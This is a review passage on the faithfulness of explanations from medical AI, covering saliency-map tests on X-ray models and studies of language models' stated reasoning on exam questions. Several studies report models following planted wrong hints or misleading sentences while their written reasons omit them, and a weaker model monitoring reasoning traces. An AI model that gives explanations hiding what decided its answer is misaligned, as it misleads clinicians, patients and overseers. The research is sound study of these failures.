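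In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heat map changes when the model loses what it has learned. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so they took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and replaced its weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting from the output, until all of them were random. At each of the 17 steps, they redrew the heat maps and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

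Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomised, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change. Neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation result by a Grad-CAM map. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but people could still make out the shape of a bird after several blocks of weights had been randomised.

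In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, even though the networks had learned nothing general about what a 0 looks like.

A map that stays the same under these tests cannot show what the model learned, because training made no difference to it. If two chest X-ray models, one trained to detect pneumonia and one with random weights, both produced maps that traced the ribs and the border of the heart, a doctor could not tell from the maps which model had been trained. The pattern comes mainly from the X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes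 in brightness without using a trained model, and found that they looked strikingly alike. The maps can also look medically sensible, since the edges in a chest X-ray are the edges of organs.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of a randomisation test depends on the images. Almost any method will highlight a single object on a plain background, whatever the model's weights. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed the test. So failing on one set of images doesn't show that a method is unreliable on all of them. Nor is passing enough to show that a method is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still give a wrong picture of what they do.

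### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Researchers in medical imaging have mostly compared heat maps with outlines that radiologists drew around the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods this way on two public sets of chest X-rays. One set had outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in 246 test images, and the other had boxes around pneumonia in 601.

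They scored each map by how well its brightness separated the pixels inside the outline from those outside, with 1 as a perfect score. For comparison, they also scored a network trained specifically to mark the disease and the average of all the outlines in the earlier images. That average is a fixed picture that doesn't depend on the patient or the model.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
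| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average of earlier outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions rather than single pixels, matched the radiologists best and was the only method to do significantly better than the fixed picture. But it was also among the methods least sensitive to the model. It failed the randomisation test on both sets of images because its maps changed too little after the model had lost everything it had learned.

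Five of the eight methods failed the randomisation test on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed in the 2018 experiments. This may be because Arun and colleagues used different images and a different pass mark, which required the map to change as much as it would between two different patients' X-rays. The difference in results supports the objection that these tests depend on how researchers set them up.

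They also trained the same kind of network twice from different random starting points and compared the maps. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the pneumothorax maps ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, to 0.64 for XRAI. Two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. As with retrained risk scores, some of the difference between maps may come from the models rather than the mapping methods. Still, when a hospital updates its software, the explanation for the same X-ray could change even if the diagnosis does not.

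Heat maps also mark findings less accurately than radiologists do. CheXlocalize, a public collection of chest X-rays, includes two radiologists' reference outlines of ten findings. Three other radiologists marked the same findings independently. Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% worse than that of these three radiologists. The gap was 76% for lung lesions and was generally larger for findings that were smaller or more irregular in shape. On two findings, however, Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists'.

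The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is harder to interpret. The model detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.97, yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of images. Comparing the map with the outlines can't show whether the map misrepresented what the model used or the model recognised these patients from something other than the device.

An outline records where a person sees disease, so agreement with it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Suppose a model detects pneumothorax mostly from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the tube and get a low score, because much of the tube lies outside the outline, as Arun and colleagues point out. A false map that highlighted the trapped air would get a high score. Similarly, the fixed picture beat most of the heat map methods on pneumonia, although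 it could not have been faithful to any model.

Developers still check heat maps by eye and against outlines because they have nothing better, and sometimes they have no outlines. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* describes a system that looks for signs of tuberculosis on the chest X-rays of immigrants and refugees bound for the United States. Its developers examined a small selection of Grad-CAM and XRAI maps without outlines to compare them with, and called the exercise exploratory. Given XRAI's results on randomised models, a bright patch over a refugee's lung would be weak evidence that the system had found tuberculosis there.

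### What newer models have changed

Many newer systems use transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how much weight to give each one. These attention weights can be displayed as a heat map. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, cites a study in which attention maps matched areas of pneumothorax better than Grad-CAM and physicians rated them more highly. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper presents attention maps as the better method.

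These are improvements in plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires changing the image and checking how the output changes. The obvious way is to cover a region with a grey square and run the model again, but the output may change because a grey square is unusual in a scan, rather than because of what it covers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reviews attempts to avoid this problem. One is to remove the regions that are brightest on the heat map from the training images too, then retrain the model. The paper reports that when Hooker and colleagues did this, several methods ranked regions little better than chance. For transformers, it recommends making the model skip the patch instead of covering it, and notes that researchers in medical imaging seldom do so.

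In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied a covering test to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. When such a model reports an enlarged heart, for example, the software can show the attention from the text to each patch of the X-ray. They divided each image into 256 patches, covered them one at a time with plain grey and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared the ranking of patches by this fall with the ranking by attention. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

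The correlation between a patch's attention and its importance to the answer was −0.10, −0.05 and −0.17 for three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. Patches with more attention were, if anything, slightly less important. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. A heat map would suggest that the model had used the patient's chest X-ray, when its answer had depended mostly on the wording of the question.

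The MedGemma version with the worst correlation also answered most consistently when the researchers rephrased a question, so consistent answers are no sign that the heat map is right.

The correlations were all small, and those for MedGemma on a second dataset were slightly positive, at about 0.06, so it is safer to conclude that attention was nearly unrelated to importance than that the two were negatively related. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* also warns about using coverings like the grey squares with transformers, though Sadanandan and Behzadan report that no other filling they tried made the correlation positive. The models had about 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the largest models might give different results.

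To check their method, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied Grad-CAM to two older convolutional classifiers trained only on chest X-rays. The resulting maps matched radiologists' outlines better than chance on every measure, which they take as evidence that the fault lies in the vision-language heat maps. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because the brightest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of images for one of the classifiers and in 39.7% for the best kind of map from one MedGemma version. When they revealed an image piece by piece in the order the classifier's map suggested, the score on their measure was 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order, so the map carried only a little information about what the model used.

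CheXagent, a model specialised for chest X-rays, doesn't expose its attention, so the researchers tested the model itself rather than a heat map. They covered the area a radiologist had marked and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. Covering the marked area had a much larger effect on one dataset, but there was no clear difference on another. A model may therefore use the right part of the image at the hospital where developers checked it but rely on something else at another hospital.

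### When heat maps exposed a shortcut

Heat maps have helped to find serious faults. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that such models relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, gives text markers on X-rays as an example. If the COVID-19 images come mostly from one hospital and the healthy ones from another, the style of the marker predicts the label.

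Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how researchers first ran the models on new datasets and saw performance fall, which suggested that the models relied on shortcuts. They then drew heat maps to look for those shortcuts. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The researchers also transformed the images with generative software and edited some by hand, to test whether the highlighted areas affected the output. Running the models on new data first mattered because, if the researchers had drawn only a few maps and those had happened to highlight the lungs, they might have been reassured.

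At least one of the faulty models had reached several hospitals, though Imaging Technology News reports that it was unclear whether anyone used it for patients. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built shortcuts into models so that they knew what the models used. For a model that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of all the children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background instead. They repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as defective if adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images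 moved more than 85% of them into the category that had that feature in training.

The heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and chose images that contained it, but in images without the tag, the maps had nothing to highlight. The defective model's maps differed from a sound model's, often considerably, but a user with only one model has nothing to compare them with. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it, because it had no distinctive mark for the map to highlight.

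The maps also often highlighted the tag when the model was sound and did not use it. A bright patch over a hospital marker is therefore a reason to investigate, but showing that the marker affected the output requires testing the model on an edited image.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a defective model, the median answer was 4 without any explanation. With SmoothGrad heat maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The maps made people slightly more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when people were warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance. These results may not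 apply to clinicians judging patients' scans.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some may be effective. But even if the maps contain a trace of the shortcut, someone has to notice it and recognise it as a fault.

The COVID-19 work is compatible with these experiments because DeGrave and colleagues already had evidence of a fault, the shortcuts were visible, and they could alter images and run the models again. Developers can usually do the same. They can test a model on patients from other hospitals, list possible shortcuts such as markers, tubes and scanner types, draw maps for images that contain them, and then remove each shortcut to see whether the output changes. Heat maps can also help to improve a model directly. *Instance-level quantitative saliency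 in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* cites work in which information from the maps improved a system's detection of lesions and reduced the share of false detections.

A clinician with one patient and one map can do almost none of this. A highlighted arrow or corner of the film is a useful warning, like the eyeball in the brain scan, but a highlighted lung offers little reassurance. Studies of readers can test whether clinicians draw that distinction in practice.

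Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the contrast and grain of the whole image. Suppose a mobile scanner serves homeless shelters and migrant reception centres, where tuberculosis is more common, and a model learns to associate its images with the disease. A heat map will still be brightest somewhere, quite possibly over the lungs. This would look like an ordinary chest finding to the radiologist, even though the patient's score was higher because of where the X-ray was taken. Race presents the same difficulty, since models can recognise it from X-rays.

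## Do a language model's stated reasons show how it reached a medical answer?

A heat map leaves the radiologist to guess why a region mattered, but a language model can state its reasons in words, for example that the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, so the most likely diagnosis is meningitis. Such reasons are easier to check than a heat map, because anyone can remove the stiff neck from the question and see whether the answer changes. In tests like this on medical questions, researchers have found that many stated reasons make no difference to the answer, and that models often don't mention something that did decide it. The rates depend heavily on the model and the test, and some of the most striking figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

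### Why reasons written before the answer can still be post hoc

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. When it writes its reasoning before its answer, the answer can depend on the reasoning, on the question directly, or on both. If a phrase in the question already points strongly to meningitis, the model may write three sensible sentences about meningitis and then give the answer it would have given without them.

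Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, collect evidence that a model's stated reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer. For example, researchers who traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined an actual calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. In another example, a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but it had worked backwards, using an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

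Barez and colleagues suggest that a language model's stated reasons can misrepresent how it reached an answer because the model runs many computations in parallel, while a written explanation is a single sequence of steps. Such an explanation can describe at most one of several routes to the answer. The researchers expect this mismatch to persist in larger models, although much of the evidence comes from small ones.

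Sometimes, though, the written steps are the computation. On a hard problem, a model may need to write down intermediate results to get the answer, much as people need paper for long division. The paper accepts this and concludes that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. A strong model's answer is least likely to depend on its written reasoning when the task is an exam question it can answer immediately.

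Developers of medical AI often assume that a model's stated reasons show how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and did extra manual checks on those about medicine. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim was true only if the written reasoning accurately described the model's computation.

### Deleting the facts a model cites

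The most direct test is to delete a fact that the model cites and ask the question again. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers asked each model to list at most five reasoning steps and support each one with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

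They take this as a sign that many of the reasons were post hoc, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. He has Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The first quotation they blacked out was "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information. Even if they had removed every mention of the infections, the silver hair and abnormal blood cells would have remained, and those might be enough for the diagnosis. The stars in the TREWS alert had the same weakness.

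The 10% figure therefore shows that few of the cited facts were necessary on their own, not that the model ignored them. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one fact at a time gives only a lower bound on influence. They also point out that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones (31% versus 5% for GPT-5). But GPT-5 had got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong, so the 31% is based on very few questions. Average accuracy still fell slightly for all three models.

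*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* reports a similar test of six other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's MedGemma, on 150 MedQA questions. Removing a concept the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. The paper presents this difference as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

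There are less worrying explanations. When several clues in a question point to the same answer, a model is more likely to answer correctly and less likely to change its answer if one clue is deleted. Some of the models also sometimes gave different answers to an unchanged question. OpenBioLLM, the least consistent, repeated its answer in only 73% of runs. Some of the changes after a deletion may therefore have been due to chance, and these would be most common on questions where the model was unsure and often wrong.

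The paper also found, without relying on deletions, that MedGemma and another model, MiniMax-M2.5, chose the same answer 94% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. Differences in wording may explain part of this low overlap. Still, if a second model gives the same diagnosis, a clinician should not assume that it gives the same reasons.

### Comparing what mattered with what the model mentions

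Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) introduce a more careful measure, *causal concept faithfulness*, in *Walk the Talk?*. They break each question into concepts, such as the patient's vital signs or refusal of treatment, and give each concept two scores.

The first score is the concept's causal effect, which is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes or disappears. For a question x and a concept C,

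CE(x, C) = the average, over altered versions x′ of the question, of D_KL( P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

P(Y | x) is the probability that the model gives each possible answer to x. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

A concept's effect is zero if removing it leaves the probabilities of the model's answers unchanged. Suppose a model normally chooses answer A in 90% of runs and answer B in 10%. If removing the concept changes this to 80% and 20%, the effect is about 0.04. If removing it changes this to an even split, the effect is about 0.51.

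The second score, the explanation-implied effect EE(x, C), is the probability that the model's explanations present the concept as having influenced the answer, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. An explanation that leaves out the concept implies that the concept had no influence.

The faithfulness of the explanations for one question is the correlation between the two scores across its concepts:

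F(x) = PCC( CE(x, C), EE(x, C) )

PCC is the Pearson correlation. It is close to 1 if the explanations mention a concept more often the more it matters, and negative if they mostly mention the concepts that matter least. Unlike the score from a simple deletion test, PCC also falls when a model leaves out a fact that mattered. Matton and colleagues ran each question 50 times, so a single chance change of answer had little effect on the result.

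The medical test used 30 MedQA questions about patients, from which GPT-4o removed one concept at a time. GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.50 for faithfulness (90% credible interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o's scored 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scored 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). These intervals overlap too much to show whether GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave the most faithful explanations. The scores do suggest that the concepts the three models mentioned were only loosely related to the ones that had influenced their answers.

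One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and food. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned her mental status on arrival, although it had the largest effect on the answer of any concept, at 0.32. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. The score for this question was −0.27, with a wide interval from −0.75 to 0.22. A doctor checking the explanation would probably take her blood pressure again and wouldn't think to ask whether she had really been alert on arrival.

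The method can fail when concepts are correlated, for much the same reason that SHAP has trouble with correlated inputs. GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when editing the questions. On a non-medical task, the method also revealed explanations that left out a person's social identity even though that identity had changed the answer.

### Changing a clinical fact

Researchers can also alter a fact and check whether the reasoning changes to match. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models with 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the written reasoning and 13 to the question. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and named the same drug as before.

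Their main result covers edits that changed a patient's age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition or negated a finding, for example from "reports fever" to "does not report fever". For each edit they checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
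| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

These figures come from 11 open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and cover 10,615 edited questions. The share of edits that changed neither the reasoning nor the answer ranged from 26% for one model to 96% for another. To make sure this was not just a matter of wording, Xu and colleagues used a language model to check whether the reasoning used the new fact in any form, and the overall share was 74.3%.

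The 72.9% includes harmless omissions as well as worrying cases, so it is not a failure rate. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither thought the edit had clearly made a different answer correct, so keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. A faithful explanation also doesn't need to mention a fact that didn't influence the answer. The worrying cases are those like the mountain sickness question, where the reasoning repeats a fact that the question no longer contains.

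The 16.6% is better evidence of unfaithfulness. In these cases the answer changed although the reasoning did not mention the edit, which was the only difference. The models always took the most probable next word, so random variation doesn't explain the change. However, almost half of these cases came from two of the 11 models. One of them was Meditron-7B, whose reasoning often broke down altogether.

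Xu and colleagues also damaged the written reasoning without changing the question. They cut the reasoning short, deleted a step, changed a number or swapped two steps, and then let the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy across all 14 models was about zero. Nine of the open models also answered without writing any reasoning first, and on the median measure they did about as well. The written reasoning therefore contributed little to accuracy on these exam questions. However, the models still had the question, so they could have solved the problem again without using the damaged reasoning.

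The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer. They do not go as far as calling it unfaithful, and they accept that it might still help someone check an answer. They included the three closed models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, only in the tests that looked at answers, because they had not stored those models' reasoning text. The 72.9% figure therefore does not cover any of the commercial models in the study.

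### Planting a wrong answer

Researchers can plant an influence in a question to show that a model's explanation can leave out something that affected its answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each of their 100 questions stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Correct without hint | Correct with wrong hint | Followed wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
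| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | Almost never |

This is much stronger evidence than the deletions provide. The models answered most of the questions correctly without the hint, so the hint must have caused most of the errors. GPT-5's explanation would have given a reader medical arguments for a wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from the hint. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but it followed the hint equally often whether or not it mentioned it. When the hint was correct, none of the three models mentioned it.

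The instructions called for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room for a full account. The researchers also detected mentions by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed subtler ones.

The same models resisted a less obvious influence. In another experiment, B was the correct answer in all three worked examples before each question, but the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. According to Barez and colleagues, biases of this kind had lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, so newer models may be more robust to them. However, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39% when the answer options were shuffled.

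A doctor may record a mistaken diagnosis, and colleagues may copy it from note to note until it looks like established history. With such errors in mind, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version the sentence gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong answer. In another it only asserted that the wrong answer was correct, which nobody would write in a medical record. They tested R1-14B (a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and the commercial model GPT-5.4. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they also checked whether the reply mentioned the added sentence.

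| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer after false evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong answer after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Reply did not mention the false evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Reply did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

GPT-5.4 was the hardest to mislead, but a bare assertion still led it to the wrong answer about half the time. The assertions had more influence than the false evidence, yet fewer replies mentioned them. GPT-5.4 had followed the assertion in 61% of the replies that did not mention it, but it had followed the false evidence in only 2% of the replies that did not mention that evidence, so those replies usually had nothing to disclose.

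A false assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient. Ignoring a false claim is right, but if a model gave a patient's true statements equally little weight, its explanation might well contain no sign of it.

GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and is the newest model in any of these studies. They leave open how more recent models behave.

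### Reasoning that users cannot see

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they reply. Commercial developers generally withhold the full trace, so a doctor or patient sees only the reply, which may include a short explanation.

Linzmayer and Elhadad could read the full reasoning traces of the two open models. The traces mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, far more often than the replies did. The gap was largest for gpt-oss-120b. Its traces mentioned the sentence at least 94% of the time, but only 7% of its replies did when the sentence was a bare assertion. The replies often left out information that a clinician needed and that was in the trace.

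They then gave the traces and replies to a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had it look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers, it caught 78% of the corrupted ones when it read gpt-oss-120b's traces. When it read only the replies, its best result for any model was 32%. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote GPT-4.1-mini's instructions after studying the same data. The difference is still large enough to matter to a hospital that buys a model without access to its traces.

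### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable account of a large computation has to leave things out, and a model might omit the hint for brevity. If so, they reason, the hint should appear if the model explains the same answer enough times.

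When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% that at least one of 16 explanations from the model gemma-3-4b mentioned it. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50%. Generating more explanations made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or visual marks. All three models were small, and the questions covered general knowledge and reasoning rather than medicine.

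Their other argument is that the written reasoning can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same in medicine. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They pasted the first part of each trace under a copy of the question without that sentence and let the model finish. The model became more likely to give the planted answer as the pasted part got longer. When the misleading sentence had offered false evidence, the probability typically passed one half about a third of the way through the trace. When it had been a bare assertion, this happened about 70% of the way through. The reasoning in these traces therefore helped to produce the answer, even though it left out the sentence that had influenced it.

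So some written reasoning is informative, but this is of limited help to a clinician, who reads one explanation rather than 16. If that explanation leaves out the copied diagnosis that decided the answer, nobody will know to correct the record.

Barez and colleagues partly accept another defence of stated reasons, that they can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model reached it differently. For example, a model may reach a diagnosis by matching it to similar cases and then justify it from textbook knowledge. The justification is useful if the doctor treats it as an argument and checks it against the patient. A patient without medical training usually can't do that and has to decide whether to believe it.

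### Whether lay readers trust the answers

Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 health questions from an online forum. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians' scores for medical accuracy were 4.03 for GPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini, and they judged GPT-5's answers the least likely to cause harm. The lay raters scored the models similarly on trustworthiness, with 3.98 for GPT-5 and 3.91 for Claude. They found GPT-5's answers the hardest to understand, and tended to find them harder when the physicians had rated them more accurate and complete.

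None of these ratings measures faithfulness. Even the comparison between models is tentative, because there were so few raters, they agreed only moderately, and Claude's answers were limited in length.

An earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), had similar results. Its participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. But in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some people distrusted AI on health regardless of what it wrote, and many valued a human professional's training and experience. Others found the AI's answers more trustworthy because of their objective tone.

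The ten lay raters in the study by Afolabi and colleagues were about 25 years old on average. All were students or graduates, and nine lived in Europe. Their ratings can't show how a patient with little schooling, or one reading in a second language, would judge the same answers.

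## Can an explanation hide that race or sex changed the output?

When a planted hint decides a language model's answer, the model's written reasons often leave the hint out. A patient's race or sex can influence an answer in much the same way, and nobody has to plant it, because it often appears in the first line of the record. Researchers test for this by changing the patient's identity and nothing else:

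1. Give the model a case, and keep its answer and its explanation.
2. Change the patient's race, sex or some other part of their identity, leave the clinical facts alone, and run the case again.
3. If the answer changes, check whether the explanation names identity as a reason.

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes but kept their ages, skills and personalities the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. If age, skills and personality had decided the answer, the model would have kept preferring the 26-year-old. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender. Each explanation looked reasonable on its own, and the influence of gender became visible only when the researchers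 compared the two versions.

An answer may also change by chance, as in the tests that deleted facts. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an audit in which six models changed their answers in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs of identical runs. If a model changes 12% of its answers after an identity swap and 10% when rerun unchanged, the swap probably had very little effect.

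### Does a patient's identity change medical answers?

It can. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a test in which Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social identity. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. These differences appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple comparisons. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports similar effects in Chinese models, including Qwen, which rated women as needing less pain medication.

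Newer evidence on pain points the other way. Young and Matthews gave 17 models up to 56 pain cases, each with patients of four races and both sexes. Some versions stated race and sex, and others only suggested them through the patient's name. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The models' ratings of how much pain a patient was in barely changed with race or sex. The estimates for opioid decisions were less precise, and in the first of the two experiments the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race or sex, since the same White man got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on that choice. Every model also had to write a one-sentence reason for its answer, but Young and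 Matthews did not analyse those reasons.

The results also depend on what researchers compare. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one line of background to each of 352 records of children in an emergency department. They told the models to ignore race, language, insurance and similar details when rating urgency. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its rating in 19.0% of cases when the line described the child as Black and in 15.9% when it described the child as White. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from adding a line at all. This model gave identical ratings when the researchers repeated a run, so the changes were not random variation.

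So a patient's identity changes medical answers in some models and tasks but makes no detectable difference in others, and an explanation can hide identity's influence only where it has one.

### What written reasons leave out

Matton and colleagues looked for such omissions in 30 questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to choose which of them is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined". The men's wealth had a large effect on GPT-4o's answer (0.64 on the measure of causal effect they also used for medical questions), while the men's tasks had almost none (0.03). Yet GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned the tasks and never mentioned wealth.

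GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When Matton and colleagues deleted the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. They suggest that safety training had made the model cautious whenever a question mentioned a social group. When they swapped the men's wealth instead, both GPT models became more likely to call the man asking for help incompetent if he was rich, so the hidden influence was not simple prejudice against the poor. Across the 30 questions, the GPT models' explanations consistently left identity out, whether or not it had affected the answer.

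The same researchers found that demographic facts had little effect on the GPT models' answers to medical exam questions, and that the models rarely cited these facts in their explanations. Omitting them was therefore mostly accurate, so the results from stereotype questions don't necessarily apply to medicine.

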